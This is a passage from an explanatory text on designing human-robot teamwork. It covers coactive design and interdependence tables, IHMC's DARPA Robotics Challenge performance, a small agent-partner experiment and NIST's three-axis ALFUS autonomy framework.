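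The result would apply only to that camera in those conditions, and even then it could mislead. Bradshaw and colleagues cited a "law of stretched systems", according to which organizations use any improvement to demand more or faster work. If the service plans to use the time saved at level 6 to give each operator six drones, the researcher has to test operators with six drones, because an operator with only one has much more time to notice the wrong truck.

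## How does coactive design work?

In coactive design, the designer asks what the people and machines doing a job need from one another, then builds the machine and its controls to provide it. Designers who use autonomy levels instead ask how much of the job the machine should do by itself. Johnson and colleagues outlined coactive design in 2011, and *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turned it into a procedure with a worksheet called the interdependence analysis table. Many of the examples come from humanoid robots at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), where Johnson worked.

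### A different question

In 2011, Johnson and colleagues used the history of drones to explain the change. Engineers first asked whether a drone could fly steadily and follow a route without help. Once it could, they asked what they were willing to let it do alone. When the Pentagon began planning for groups of drones, designers also had to ask how several drones and their operators could work as a team. Nobody can answer this question by studying one drone's self-sufficiency or self-directedness.

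The "myths" paper makes a similar point about people. A Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous but depends on teammates for jobs that no individual could do, and the team depends on other units. Bradshaw and colleagues also asked what could trouble a busy group more than a colleague who does every task well alone but can't coordinate with anyone.

In undated slides that share the 2014 paper's title, Johnson argued that more capable machines need more sophisticated collaborative skills, much as the Defense Science Board had expected coordination to matter more. But a welding robot in a fenced-off cell may need less from people as it improves, and Bradshaw and colleagues accepted that minimizing human involvement makes sense for some manufacturing jobs. Coactive design suits joint activity, in which each party's actions depend on the other's over a sustained period.

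Even a small design change shows the difference between the two questions. Suppose a computer lists some options and waits for the operator to request a choice before it selects one. If the designer removes the request, the computer becomes more autonomous by the usual measure. Johnson and colleagues pointed out that the operator may also lose the chance to steer the selection and a view of the options. These losses may not matter in a particular job, but a designer who thinks only about the level of autonomy might not notice them.

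### Required and optional help

The method depends on a broad notion of capacity, which covers all the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that someone or something needs to do an activity competently alone. To fetch a soda, a robot needs the refrigerator's location, the ability to open it and recognize the can, and enough battery charge for the trip. If it lacks any of these, it is dependent in that situation.

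Interdependence consists of the relationships that the parties use to manage such dependencies. Johnson and colleagues distinguished two kinds:

- **Required interdependence** (which they called "hard") exists when one party lacks a capacity that the job demands. A robot that can lift only 50 pounds needs help with a heavier load.
- **Optional interdependence** (which they called "soft") exists when a party could manage alone, but help would make the work more reliable or efficient. A person might help a robot that usually recognizes coffee mugs but sometimes gets them wrong.

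They suggested, from their own observations, that good teams often differ from great ones in how well they handle optional interdependence. The paper contains no measurements to support this. Designers still have good reason to look for optional help, because someone who checks only for missing capacities will list "recognizes mugs" as a finished feature and never consider how a person could catch recognition mistakes.

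Helping also creates new needs, so a designer who adds one relationship should expect to find others. A blind person may rely on a guide dog to get around, but then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, an operator who helps a robot recognize mugs needs a clear picture of the mug, and the robot has to wait for the answer.

### Observability, predictability and directability

The 2014 paper uses a robot from Fong's 2001 thesis to show what a relationship of this kind demands from a design. The robot could avoid obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it was possible to drive through one. When it was unsure, it sent a picture to the operator's handheld computer with a yes-or-no question. This arrangement had three properties:

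- **Observability** means that partners can see the relevant parts of one another's state and of the task. Here, the operator could see the obstacle.
- **Predictability** means that partners can anticipate one another's actions well enough to rely on them. The operator could count on the robot to ask for help when it was unsure.
- **Directability** means that partners can influence one another's actions. The operator's answer determined what the robot did next.

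All three properties apply to both the human and the robot. For example, a robot might need to detect that its operator is busy with something else. Johnson and colleagues also warned that the goal is to provide enough of each property, not as much as possible. An operator who gets a question about every pebble will soon stop reading the questions carefully.

If the operator didn't answer in time, Fong's robot made the decision itself. A designer could give another robot the same display and the same question but make it wait indefinitely for an answer. Both robots would be observable, predictable and directable, so the designer has to choose between them on other grounds. Sheridan and Verplank's list does distinguish them, placing Fong's robot at level 6 and the other at level 5.

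### Identify, build and check again

Coactive design has three processes. Designers identify possible interdependence, then choose which relationships to support and build mechanisms for them, and finally evaluate how each change affects the rest of the system. They normally repeat these processes as the system develops.

**Identification** starts with an ordinary task analysis that breaks the job into subtasks. The analyst lists the capacities each subtask requires and judges who could perform it and who could help. This takes detailed knowledge of the task, the team and the setting, and the analyst has to revise the judgments as the design changes. For instance, an operator in another building can't see the site without a video feed, so the analyst's judgment of what the operator could do depends on an interface that the analysis is supposed to help design.

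The IHMC team used the method in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. The operator could easily recognize the hose, so the team didn't write software for that. Because of network delays of at least half a second, the operator could do almost nothing to keep the robot balanced, so the team put a lot of work into reliable walking. The operator and the robot could each position the robot's hand, but neither did it perfectly, so the team supported both.

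**Selection and implementation** is less systematic. Johnson and colleagues expected the choice of mechanisms to remain "more of an art than a science", judged mainly by whether the mechanisms are sufficient. One mechanism can sometimes meet several needs. For example, an operator can use regular progress updates to see how the work is going and when it is finished.

**Evaluation of change** is necessary because a useful feature can damage an existing relationship. The IHMC team learned this when it recorded a successful hose pickup as a script and had the robot replay it. The robot couldn't check its own grasp, and the replay gave the operator no chance to check it either. After many failures, the team let the operator preview each action and go through the script step by step, but any error still meant abandoning the script and making a new one. In the final version, the operator could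 also change, repeat or skip an action.

This example is better evidence for the team's diagnosis than for the table's usefulness in avoiding mistakes. The table showed that the robot couldn't verify its grasp, but the team built the script anyway and found the problem through failure. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that a creative designer could have invented their mechanisms without coactive design, but argued that the method provides a repeatable procedure and reasonable criteria for judging the results.

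### How to read the table

Each row of an interdependence analysis table contains a task, a subtask and a capacity that the subtask requires. The columns list alternative ways to assign the work. Each alternative has one performer that does the work and one or more supporters that might help. The analyst gives every party a color, and the color's meaning depends on the party's role.

| Color | For the performer | For a supporter |
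|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it without help | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Must help, because the performer lacks capacity |
| Red | Has no capacity | Can't help |

The analyst then looks for informative color combinations. An orange performer with an orange supporter means the two must work together, while two yellows mean that help is optional but could prevent mistakes. A yellow performer with a red supporter is a warning, because the performer will sometimes fail and nobody can compensate.

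The double meanings make the table easy to misread. Red indicates a problem with a performer but may be harmless for a supporter, since a completely reliable performer needs no help. Tai (2021), an engineer at ST Engineering Land Systems, recommended exploring categories that don't depend on color and adding a required specification for each capacity. Specifying how heavy a load the robot must lift, for example, would give two analysts the same standard for choosing between yellow and orange.

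### A robot at a door

Going through a door is a good test because it looks like a single task but requires several capacities. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (Calvert, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) divides going through a push door with a lever handle into four parts: approaching the door, turning the handle to release the latch, pushing the door open and walking through.

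The table below covers the first two parts, with invented ratings for an invented robot whose operator is in another building. In alternative A, the robot performs each step and the operator supports it, and in alternative B they swap roles.

| Capacity needed | A: robot performs | A: operator supports | B: operator performs | B: robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose where to stand | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
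| Keep its balance while walking | Green | Red | Red | Orange |
| Locate the handle | Yellow | Yellow | Green | Green |
| Turn the handle | Yellow | Yellow | Orange | Orange |
| Confirm that the latch is free | Red | Orange | Yellow | Yellow |

The robot sometimes stops too far from the door, but the operator can also misjudge the distance on a noisy display. The robot balances well, and the operator cannot help because of the delay in the radio link. The operator locates handles reliably, but a suggestion from the robot saves time. To turn the handle, the operator can indicate where the hand should go but relies on the robot to calculate its joint angles. Finally, the robot measures the force on its hand but has no software for judging whether the latch is free. The operator judges this from the video, and the force reading helps when the view is poor.

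Neither the robot nor the operator can open this door alone, because the robot needs the operator to check the latch and the operator needs the robot to balance and move its arm. The designer therefore mainly has to decide how much optional help to support and who should lead on each step.

Suppose the designer wants the robot to lead on everything except the latch, with the operator able to help wherever possible. Each relationship then leads to requirements for the interface or the robot's software.

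| Step | Observability | Predictability | Directability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to stand | A 3D view includes the robot, the door and nearby objects | A transparent copy of the robot appears at the chosen spot, with a warning if the handle is out of reach | The operator can drag the copy elsewhere before the robot walks |
| Locating the handle | A marker on the live video shows the robot's estimate of the handle's position | The robot asks for help before reaching if the estimate is uncertain | The operator can move the marker, and the robot uses the new position |
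| Turning the handle | The display includes the hand's position and the force on it | The operator sees the planned arm movement before it starts | The operator can pause, adjust or repeat the movement |
| Confirming that the latch is free | The operator has a view of the latch that the hand doesn't block | The robot always stops before pushing the door | The operator can have the robot push, turn the handle again or let go |

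Several of these mechanisms resemble ones that the IHMC team built for the hose task. The operator could drag a virtual hose to correct the robot's estimate of where the real one was. A virtual arm changed from green to red when the robot couldn't reach the requested position. The robot's hand hid the hose from the robot's camera during a grasp, so the team provided a 3D view that the operator could rotate.

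Balance is missing from the second table because the operator can't help with it, so the software must keep the robot upright without the operator's input. The latch adds another requirement because the robot needs the operator's help with it, and that help may become unavailable. If the radio link fails while the robot is holding the handle, the robot should let go and wait.

The requirements are specific enough for a programmer to start work, but some still need numbers. An engineer has to find out how far off the estimate of the handle's position can be before the hand misses, then use that distance to define "uncertain". The yellow ratings don't include such numbers. If the robot works alone on its three yellow steps and succeeds 95% of the time at each, it completes all three about 86% of the time, if failures are independent. At 70% per step, it completes all three about 34% of the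 time. The colors would be the same in both cases, but the second robot would need much more attention from its operator.

The table also grows quickly with the size of the team. If each of *n* parties takes a turn as performer while all the others support it, the table has *n* alternatives with *n* columns each, or *n*² columns. The door example, with two parties and five rows, needs 20 ratings. The same rows would need 125 ratings with five parties and 500 with ten. Johnson and colleagues allowed a column to represent a role or category instead of an individual, which keeps the table smaller, but a single "operator" column can hide the difference between an expert and a trainee.

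### What would a single level leave out?

The door robot waits for the operator's approval before it pushes, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's list. That level doesn't specify whether the operator can see the latch, and an operator who can't see it has no good basis for approving the push.

Level 5 for the push is also compatible with many ways of doing the earlier work. Either party can choose where to stand, alone or with help, which makes four options, and the same four apply to locating the handle. Only the robot can balance. The robot can turn the handle alone or with the operator's help, or the operator can direct the turn with help the robot must provide. The operator can check the latch with or without the force reading. This makes 4 × 4 × 1 × 3 × 2 = 96 workable arrangements. Many differ only slightly, but some would keep the operator busy throughout, while others would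 need only a quick look at the latch.

The table doesn't show what each party is permitted to do. Its colors rate only ability, so a robot that turns handles perfectly gets a green even if the building's owner has forbidden it to open that door. Johnson and colleagues count delegation and authority among the relationships designers should consider, but their color code cannot represent them. A designer could fix this by writing phrases from the autonomy levels, such as "waits for approval" or "may proceed unless stopped", next to the relevant step.

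The table is less convenient than an autonomy level for a buyer or regulator comparing robots, because it doesn't provide a summary figure and the obvious ways to derive one are unreliable. For example, an official might count the steps for which the operator needs the robot. Alternative B has two such steps. If the analyst split "turn the handle" into gripping it and rotating it, and the operator needed the robot for both, the count would rise to three even though the robot hadn't changed. Officials could compare two tables only if both followed the same rules for dividing the task into steps and choosing the colors.

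### How the method has changed

IHMC's later charts are simpler. In 2023, Calvert and colleagues used one column for the operator and one for the robot and its interface, with arrows showing dependencies and the flow of information. Each color now had the same meaning in both columns, from green for a function that generally works well to red for one that is missing or never works. The chart for approaching a task had two red entries: a preview of the whole robot at its destination and a calculation of whether it could reach its target from there. Without the preview, the operator couldn't rule out a collision, which might make the robot fall.

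This version is easier to read and gives engineers a clear list of what to fix. But it doesn't show alternative performers side by side, so a designer can't use it to compare the robot leading with the operator leading, as they can with the door table.

In *A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals*, Calvert, Penco and colleagues (2024) used arrows toward the operator to represent observability and predictability, and arrows toward the robot to represent directability. In their system, either the robot could detect the position of the door handle or the operator could set it, so the software still supported more than one way of doing the job.

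Johnson also presented joint activity graphs, which are models of shared work that software can run directly. Each graph represents the structure of an activity, the process for carrying it out and the possible interactions between participants. Every machine on the team runs the same graph, using the information available to that machine. Johnson contrasted these graphs with behavior trees, branching structures of conditions and actions that many roboticists use to control a single robot. But in 2024 Calvert and colleagues, who also worked at IHMC, adapted behavior trees and synchronized them with the operator's interface. Designers can therefore apply coactive design without using Johnson's graphs.

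A different group tackled the subjectivity of the ratings by defining interdependence formally. *Who is Helping Whom* (2025) treats it as a pair of actions by different agents, where everything that the earlier action makes true is a precondition of the later one:

$$add(a_j^{t_0}) \subseteq pre(a_i^{t_0+k})$$

Here, agent *j* acts at time *t*₀ and agent *i* acts *k* steps later. If one agent makes an onion available and the other then picks it up to cook it, the two actions form such a pair. The pair is constructive only if it contributes to the goal and the agents aren't just passing the onion back and forth. An analyst can find these pairs in a record of a team's actions without using color ratings.

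The definition is better suited to evaluating a team than to designing one, because the record exists only after the team has acted. It also covers only help that satisfies a precondition. A robot could keep walking without an operator's warning that the floor is wet, so the definition excludes the warning unless the analyst makes receiving one a precondition for walking. Much of the optional help Johnson and colleagues valued is of this kind.

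The basic procedure has hardly changed since 2014. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, a June 2026 thesis, describes the same three processes and cites coactive design as the motivation for its interfaces for creating and supervising robot behavior. A September paper with the same title lists the method among its main theoretical foundations, along with behavior trees and affordance templates, which are reusable sequences of actions for common tasks such as opening a drawer. Both refer to an interdependence analysis from earlier work.

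The system in the thesis is for expert operators who develop, debug and adapt the robot's behavior on real hardware. An expert who has located door handles hundreds of times might earn a green rating for that task. If a fire department bought the robot, the analyst would have to rate the firefighters separately, and would probably change some of the green ratings to yellow.

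## Does designing for interdependence give better results?

Designing for interdependence probably gives better results when people and machines share a job, but the evidence is limited. A 2012 experiment by Johnson and colleagues showed some drawbacks of neglecting interdependence, and the IHMC team finished first or second in all three rounds of a major robotics contest. Neither the experiment nor the contest compared coactive design with another way of designing the same machine.

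### A partner that never made mistakes

Johnson and colleagues had 24 students at Delft University of Technology each play a computer game with a software agent as a partner. Both moved around nine rooms, collecting colored blocks and delivering them in a set order. They couldn't see each other, and each could see only the blocks in its current room. The agent searched efficiently, remembered everything it had seen and never made a mistake. Its only messages were reports that it had finished a task.

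Every student played once in each of four conditions, which gave the agent more and more to do by itself:

1. The student gave the agent every basic command, such as going to a room or picking up a block.
2. One command covered several basic actions, such as going to a room and entering it.
3. The student told the agent to find or deliver a color, and the agent chose which rooms to search.
4. The student told the agent to achieve the goal, and the agent also chose which blocks to look for and when to deliver them.

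Johnson and colleagues ranked the conditions using Sheridan and Verplank's levels and neglect tolerance, which is how long a person can ignore a robot before it stops being productive. In condition 4, the student could ignore the agent for the whole game.

They expected more autonomy to make the agent less work to direct but harder to follow, and the students' rankings matched both expectations. The table gives the results of a Friedman test, which checks whether people rank the conditions more alike than they would by chance. A score above 7.8 is statistically significant here. Dividing the score by its maximum of 72 gives a measure of agreement, from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings.

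| What the students ranked | Friedman score | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How demanding the agent was | 34.2 | 0.48 | Less demanding as autonomy rose |
| Awareness of the agent's current and future actions | 49.7 | 0.69 | Less aware as autonomy rose |
| Which agent they would play with again | 22.2 | 0.31 | Condition 3 preferred |

The results for speed are much weaker. Average completion time improved with autonomy at first and then got worse, as predicted, but the differences weren't significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues pointed out that for 83% of the students, condition 4 wasn't the fastest, but with four conditions, chance alone would give 75%. That is 20 students instead of 18, and chance would produce a result at least that high about a quarter of the time.

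The experiment was also too small to measure speed well. Completion times varied by about 160 seconds from game to game, while a typical coordination error added about 30 seconds. If 160 seconds is the standard deviation and the games are independent, 24 students are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 130 seconds between two conditions. Detecting a 30-second difference would take about 450 students, or the same 24 students playing each condition about 19 times.

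The errors are more informative. In condition 4, the student and the agent wasted time holding blocks of the same color, which hardly ever happened in the other conditions. The agent also blocked the student from entering rooms far more often. Five of the ten lost blocks were in condition 4 and three in condition 1, though ten is too few to show a pattern. The agent spent much less time waiting for commands as its autonomy rose, but the teams didn't finish significantly faster, so the agent's extra activity didn't necessarily help.

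When asked which team performed best, 15 students chose condition 3 and only four chose condition 4. One student liked condition 3 because it was "automatic, but still have control".

None of the four conditions gave the players extra help with coordination, so the experiment shows that autonomy can create coordination problems but not that designing for interdependence solves them. A simple fifth condition could have tested this by having the agent make the same choices as in condition 4 but announce which color it was about to fetch. If the duplicated work disappeared, the cause would have been the missing announcement rather than the agent's autonomy.

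Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues later wrote in *RT4T* that performance had peaked and then declined "in time, in error rates, and in user rankings". The first part of that claim is too strong, given the p-value. *RT4T* also describes a second experiment, in which twelve people played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60% of their communication was not needed to finish the task, such as updates on where blocks were or how the work was going. This share grew when the required order of blocks made the players more dependent on one another. The players evidently thought these updates were worth the effort, but the experiment had no silent team for comparison, so we don't know how much time the updates saved.

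### Three rounds of a robotics contest

The DARPA Robotics Challenge tested robots on disaster-response jobs such as driving a vehicle, opening doors and crossing rubble, with the operators out of sight. DARPA (2013) published the scores for the trials. *DARPA Robotics Challenge Results* (Hetherington, 2015) reports the placings in the finals, where IHMC won $1 million.

| Round | IHMC | Main rivals |
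|---|---|---|
| Virtual contest, June 2013 | First, with 52 of 60 points | Worcester Polytechnic Institute 39, MIT 34 |
| Trials, December 2013 | Second, with 20 of 32 points | SCHAFT 27, Tartan Rescue 18 |
| Finals, June 2015 | Second, with all 8 tasks in 50 minutes 26 seconds | KAIST first and Tartan Rescue third, also with all 8 tasks |

The virtual contest is the best evidence for the method because every team operated the same simulated robot. DARPA limited data flow to encourage teams to make their robots autonomous. IHMC chose to rely heavily on its operator anyway and accept a penalty, which turned out to be small. It scored 95 for saving bandwidth, while scores among the top nine teams ranged from 76 to 99.

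In 2014, Johnson and colleagues credited coactive design with making the system flexible, helping it recover from problems and saving development time. The hose task illustrates the first two benefits. Over five attempts, the team ran 50 recorded scripts of robot actions, and the operator intervened in half of them. Eight scripts still failed, but the team recovered every time by retrying or using another approach.

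That ability to recover mattered a lot. Each attempt used about ten scripts. If each script had an 84% chance of working and one failure ended the attempt, an attempt would succeed only about 17% of the time. IHMC scored 19 of the 20 points available for the task.

The operator used a virtual model of the robot's arm for 99% of arm commands and controlled the joints directly for the other 1%. Without direct control, the team would have failed three of its five attempts. A designer who kept only the most frequently used features would probably have removed direct control.

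The method saved time by giving the team, which had nine months to prepare, good reasons not to build things such as hose-recognition software.

But the team had other advantages. *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's final report on the project, says a major reason for the team's success was that parts of its software could fail and restart without bringing down the robot. The team also held tryouts for operators, who had to show a high probability of earning full marks on a task and requalify whenever the software changed. They practiced on extra courses with steeper hills and thicker mud.

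IHMC earned all 20 points for walking. The team attributed this to its walking algorithm, many hours of practice and a display that colored risky footsteps. Only the display is a clear example of support for interdependence. IHMC earned 13 of 20 points on the driving task. The team ran out of time to finish its autonomous driving software, so the operator steered with the arrow keys.

In the trials, IHMC's team used a real Atlas robot, built by Boston Dynamics. The team did not plan to do the driving task and scored nothing on the ladder, which it had never practiced. Its 20 points therefore seem to have come from the other six tasks, which were worth 24. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* noted that SCHAFT's robot did very well on the ladder because it could walk with its knees pointing backward, while the Atlas robots struggled. The ladder was worth four points, more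 than half of SCHAFT's lead over IHMC, and no operator interface could have given the Atlas this physical ability.

On the first day of the finals, IHMC's robot fell twice, and the team scored seven of eight points. The robot first fell while taking a long step down from cinder blocks, a step for which the operators hadn't selected the right settings. The second fall involved a software bug, a rush against the clock and probably damage from the first fall. The team slowed down the next day and completed every task. Four people ran the robot: an operator, a co-pilot with a checklist of past mistakes, and two planners. The team concluded that a co-pilot could prevent many failures, which is a benefit of interdependence between people rather than between a person and a robot.

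### Was it the method?

A contest can't separate the effect of a design method from differences in staff, software, money and machinery. Silicon Valley Robotics' *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* reports that KAIST won with a time of 44 minutes. KAIST used a different robot, one of several with both legs and wheels that did well on flat floors. KAIST's account, *Robot System of DRC-HUBO+ and Control Strategy of Team KAIST*, describes the robot's hardware, balance and arm control, and vision software.

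The teams also used autonomy too similarly for a useful comparison. Atkeson and colleagues, who belonged to a rival team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, found that the leading Atlas teams divided the work in similar ways. Operators pointed out targets and corrected footsteps, while software handled balance. No robot in the finals was fully autonomous or fully remote-controlled. The Robot Report described Tartan Rescue's approach as similar to IHMC's. Engineers can evidently design this kind of teamwork without an interdependence table.

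MIT's team is the closest thing to a contrast with IHMC's. According to Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session*, a person might point out a tool on the screen, but MIT's robot did almost everything else itself, even when more human input might have been faster. MIT finished behind IHMC in the finals with the same type of robot. But this compares only two teams, and both had software bugs that caused falls or other trouble.

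Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, measured correlations across many teams between how a team interacted with its robot and the team's task attempts, times and serious incidents. Teams tended to do better when they balanced the operator's capabilities with the robot's and combined data from several sensors in their displays. This fits the theory behind coactive design, though teams with good displays may also have had better robots or more practice.

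The ranking depends on what counts as success. Atkeson and colleagues argued that a disaster robot is useless if people have to rescue it. They thought that, of the teams that attempted every task, only their own and Tartan Rescue would have survived both days by that standard, which excludes IHMC. They had an obvious interest in this standard, but it is reasonable for a contest about disasters. Their robot froze when its software detected that it was losing its balance, which gave the operator time to step in. This is also good evidence for joint work, from a team with a different design process.

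They also found that all of the top six teams made major operator errors, each leading to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. They concluded that better interaction between people and robots was the most cost-effective way to improve performance. This is a strong argument for working on the problem that coactive design addresses, but it doesn't show that coactive design is the best way to solve it.

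A controlled test would give several teams the same robot, task, budget and deadline. Half would use interdependence tables, and the others would start from autonomy levels or try to automate as much as possible. Operators from outside the teams would then use every system, including after an unannounced fault. Even with eight teams, four per method, the chance that all four teams using the tables would outscore all the others by luck is only 1 in 70. Researchers could also use the formal definition of interdependence in *Who is Helping Whom* to count how often the partners' actions enabled one another. This would help them check whether the method had changed the teamwork or just attracted better programmers.

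### Can a capable machine do without the support?

An engineer might object that these displays and controls compensate for weak robots, and that the money would be better spent on robots that can work alone. IHMC shared part of this ambition. The team wrote in its final report that its ultimate goal was to complete the contest's tasks "completely autonomously" with fairly high reliability. It had already added computer vision for the finals, where tighter time limits made more autonomy necessary.

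Removing the operator from balance control worked for IHMC and the other Atlas teams. But people still chose the route and adjusted risky steps, and one of IHMC's falls in the finals came from a mistake in that work.

For grasping the hose, however, the team's fully automatic script kept failing. In the version that worked, the operator paused the scripts about nine times per attempt to check on them and made about seven corrections. The operator no longer had to direct every movement, but someone had to record the scripts beforehand and watch them run. The scripts probably saved work overall, though the team didn't measure this.

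The engineer could fairly reply that a robot able to check its own grasp and try again wouldn't need most of those pauses. Better machines can remove some dependencies, and an interdependence table should change when they do. But the machine has to handle conditions its designers didn't rehearse. KAIST had trouble in the finals because a drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practiced with.

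Relying on the operator also has risks. Atkeson and colleagues' team lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes in front of the stairs. They understood that Tartan Rescue's robot had also lost communications and crashed its car, when it could easily have stopped by itself. A good interface doesn't help when the link is down, so a robot designed for teamwork still needs some ability to act safely without the operator.

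The 2012 game is a harder case for the engineer, because the agent was already as capable as its task required and still got in its partner's way. The engineer's best answer would be to remove the student. Johnson and colleagues didn't test the agent alone, so we can't tell from their results whether the student was worth having. If a pair finished in 700 seconds and the agent alone needed 1,000, it would be worth improving communication to support the partnership. But if the agent alone needed only 720, the designer might reasonably let it play alone and give the student something else to do.

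## How does ALFUS describe autonomy on three axes?

The Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems framework (ALFUS) scores a machine separately on how complex its missions are, how complex its surroundings are, and how little it depends on people. Each score usually runs from 0 to 10. A buyer can compare robots more easily with these scores than with an interdependence table.

The framework covers unmanned systems, which are powered machines, mobile or stationary, that act in the physical world with no human operator aboard. NIST excluded missiles and artillery.

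### A deadline from the Army

ALFUS began on July 18, 2003, when officials and contractors from the Departments of Defense, Energy, Transportation and Commerce met to discuss how to measure autonomy. According to NIST's *Meeting Report for the First Federal Agencies Ad Hoc Working Group Meeting* (2003), they heard about five existing sets of levels, including the AFRL scale for aircraft, and didn't agree on any of them.

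The Army needed definitions of autonomy levels most urgently, because its Future Combat Systems program had to have them for its next requirements document, due that fall. The program included the Defense Department's largest family of robots expected to become more autonomous. In its 2004 terminology, NIST called the program the working group's "first client". Many of the metrics the group later chose concern military matters such as enemy fire and rules of engagement.

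The participants disagreed about whether to use numbers. Some preferred named modes of operation, because numbers make every step up look the same size. Others replied that soldiers relate better to numbers. The group settled on a simple scale up to 10 for commanders and program managers, and a more detailed one for engineers.

Doug Gage of DARPA suggested describing autonomy as a vector, meaning a set of several numbers. *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles*, by Huang, Messina and Albus, included an early diagram of this kind, with axes for mission difficulty, environmental difficulty and the inverse of operator workload. From the start, then, the group wanted one simple number but suspected that autonomy needed several.

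The group held 17 workshops by August 2007 and published an initial version of the full framework that December. In January 2008, the group became a committee of SAE, an engineering standards organization. SAE's *ARP6128 Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* later reused many of the ALFUS definitions.

### Why isn't a washing machine highly autonomous?

Participants in the first workshop argued that autonomy must depend not only on freedom from human input but also on the complexity of the task and how well a machine adapts to its environment. They used the example of a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash cycle. On a scale that measured only freedom from human input, it would rank above a scouting robot whose operator steps in every few minutes, although the robot has a much harder job. In the briefing slides *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*,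 Huang contrasted "human-less operation" with "human-like performance".

Like the thermostat in the "myths" paper, the washing machine runs without help only because its task is so small. People have already removed most of the difficulties by enclosing the drum, fixing the program, and sorting the clothes.

To address this problem, NIST defined contextual autonomous capability, which covers the missions a system can perform, the environments in which it can perform them, and how independent of people it can be while doing so. A washing machine might score 0 for mission, 0 for environment and 9 for independence, while a good scouting robot might score 6, 6 and 7. The washing machine would rank higher on independence alone, even though the robot can handle more complex missions and environments.

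### Mission complexity

NIST divided the metrics for mission complexity into four groups:

- **Tasks and tactics:** the number of subtasks, functions and machines involved, the precision the work requires, and the number of decisions to make at the same time.
- **Collaboration:** how closely the machine works with others, from no collaboration to joint missions whose purpose it understands, and how much data they share.
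- **Planning and analysis:** how much of the mission the machine can perform without a plan made in advance, how its plans compare with an operator's, and how well it weighs costs, benefits and risks.
- **Situation awareness:** whether the machine keeps track only of itself or also of the wider situation, and whether it can project events into the future.

Missions for large teams tend to score high on complexity, but a single vehicle's mission can be complex too. NIST's examples were driving through busy traffic and identifying one person in a large city.

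These metrics mix properties of the mission with properties of the robot. A scouting mission could have the same number of subtasks for a robot and a human patrol, but the share of it that a robot can perform without a prepared plan depends on the robot's software. An engineer who reads "mission complexity 7" should therefore check whether it means that the mission is difficult or that a particular robot can handle missions of that difficulty.

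### Environmental complexity

For the environment, NIST proposed a general measure called the solution ratio. It compares all the choices open to a robot with the choices that would serve its mission:

$$\text{solution ratio} = \frac{\text{possible choices}}{\text{correct choices}}$$

In the middle of a flat, empty field, a robot can move in any direction without harm, so every choice is correct and the ratio is 1. If no choice is correct, the ratio is infinite. If the robot can't do anything, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

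NIST's later summary table uses the inverse, correct choices divided by possible ones. The table below shows both versions for a robot with 12 possible moves. The number of moves and the road example are invented.

| Situation | Possible moves | Correct moves | Possible ÷ correct | Correct ÷ possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Road between ditches | 12 | 3 | 4 | 0.25 |
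| No way to continue | 12 | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| Disabled robot | 0 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

The switch reverses the meaning of a low ratio, which indicates an easy environment under the original definition but a hard one in the summary table. The inverse is more convenient for scoring because it never exceeds 1. An engineer could subtract it from 1 and multiply the result by 10, which would give the open field a score of 0 and the road a score of 7.5. NIST hadn't defined a scale for the ratio, so this is only one possible conversion.

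The ratio also doesn't measure how hard the correct choices are to carry out. NIST compared a railway with a tunnel through rubble. Both can have a ratio of 1 because the only available path is the correct one, but the tunnel is much harder to get through. NIST therefore added a separate difficulty rating, which ranges from open ground to gaps that need careful steering to obstacles the machine physically cannot get past. A bridge 5% wider than the vehicle, which would leave a two-meter-wide vehicle five centimeters on each side, counts as "highly restrictive".

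The same place can have different solution ratios for different machines, although NIST described the ratio as independent of the system. For example, a narrow footbridge is a correct choice for a small robot but not for a truck, which may be able to cross a wide ditch that would stop the robot.

The working group's other approach was to list everything about an environment that could make it difficult. The list has nine categories, including unchanging terrain, moving obstacles, electromagnetic interference, city traffic and weather. Some entries have obvious units, such as obstacles per square kilometer. Others are hard to score separately because they affect one another. For example, NIST noted that a light vehicle might cross clay easily until heavy rain makes even simple maneuvers almost impossible.

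### Human independence

The third axis was originally called human-robot interaction. NIST renamed it human independence so that a higher score would mean more autonomy, as on the other two axes. Its main metrics are:

- **Interaction time:** the share of the mission during which operators interact with the machine.
- **Planning:** the share of the plan that people prepare in advance.
- **Type of instruction:** whether the operator assigns a whole mission, sets goals, gives a route or controls individual motors.
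- **Communication:** whether the machine can find the right person and negotiate, or depends on people to decide what it should communicate.
- **Workload:** how much effort the machine demands of its operator.

Workload is the hardest of these to measure. NIST suggested counting mouse clicks or keystrokes, or measuring how long operators could safely take their eyes off the screen. Huang also listed the operator's skill, the number of operators per machine and how often they have to intervene.

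The group considered using Sheridan's levels as another metric on this axis. His list would then have been one input to one of three scores, a much smaller role than military planners had given such lists.

Measuring interaction time can obscure the reason for the interaction. An operator might spend ten minutes freeing a robot from mud or ten minutes approving moves that the robot could have made safely alone, and the metric would count both the same. In the terms Bradshaw and colleagues later used, the robot lacks self-sufficiency in the first case and self-directedness in the second.

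Users don't have to apply every metric. The *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023), which covers tests of small drones, groups its data under the same three axes and lets users add or remove features to suit a mission.

### How does a mission get a score?

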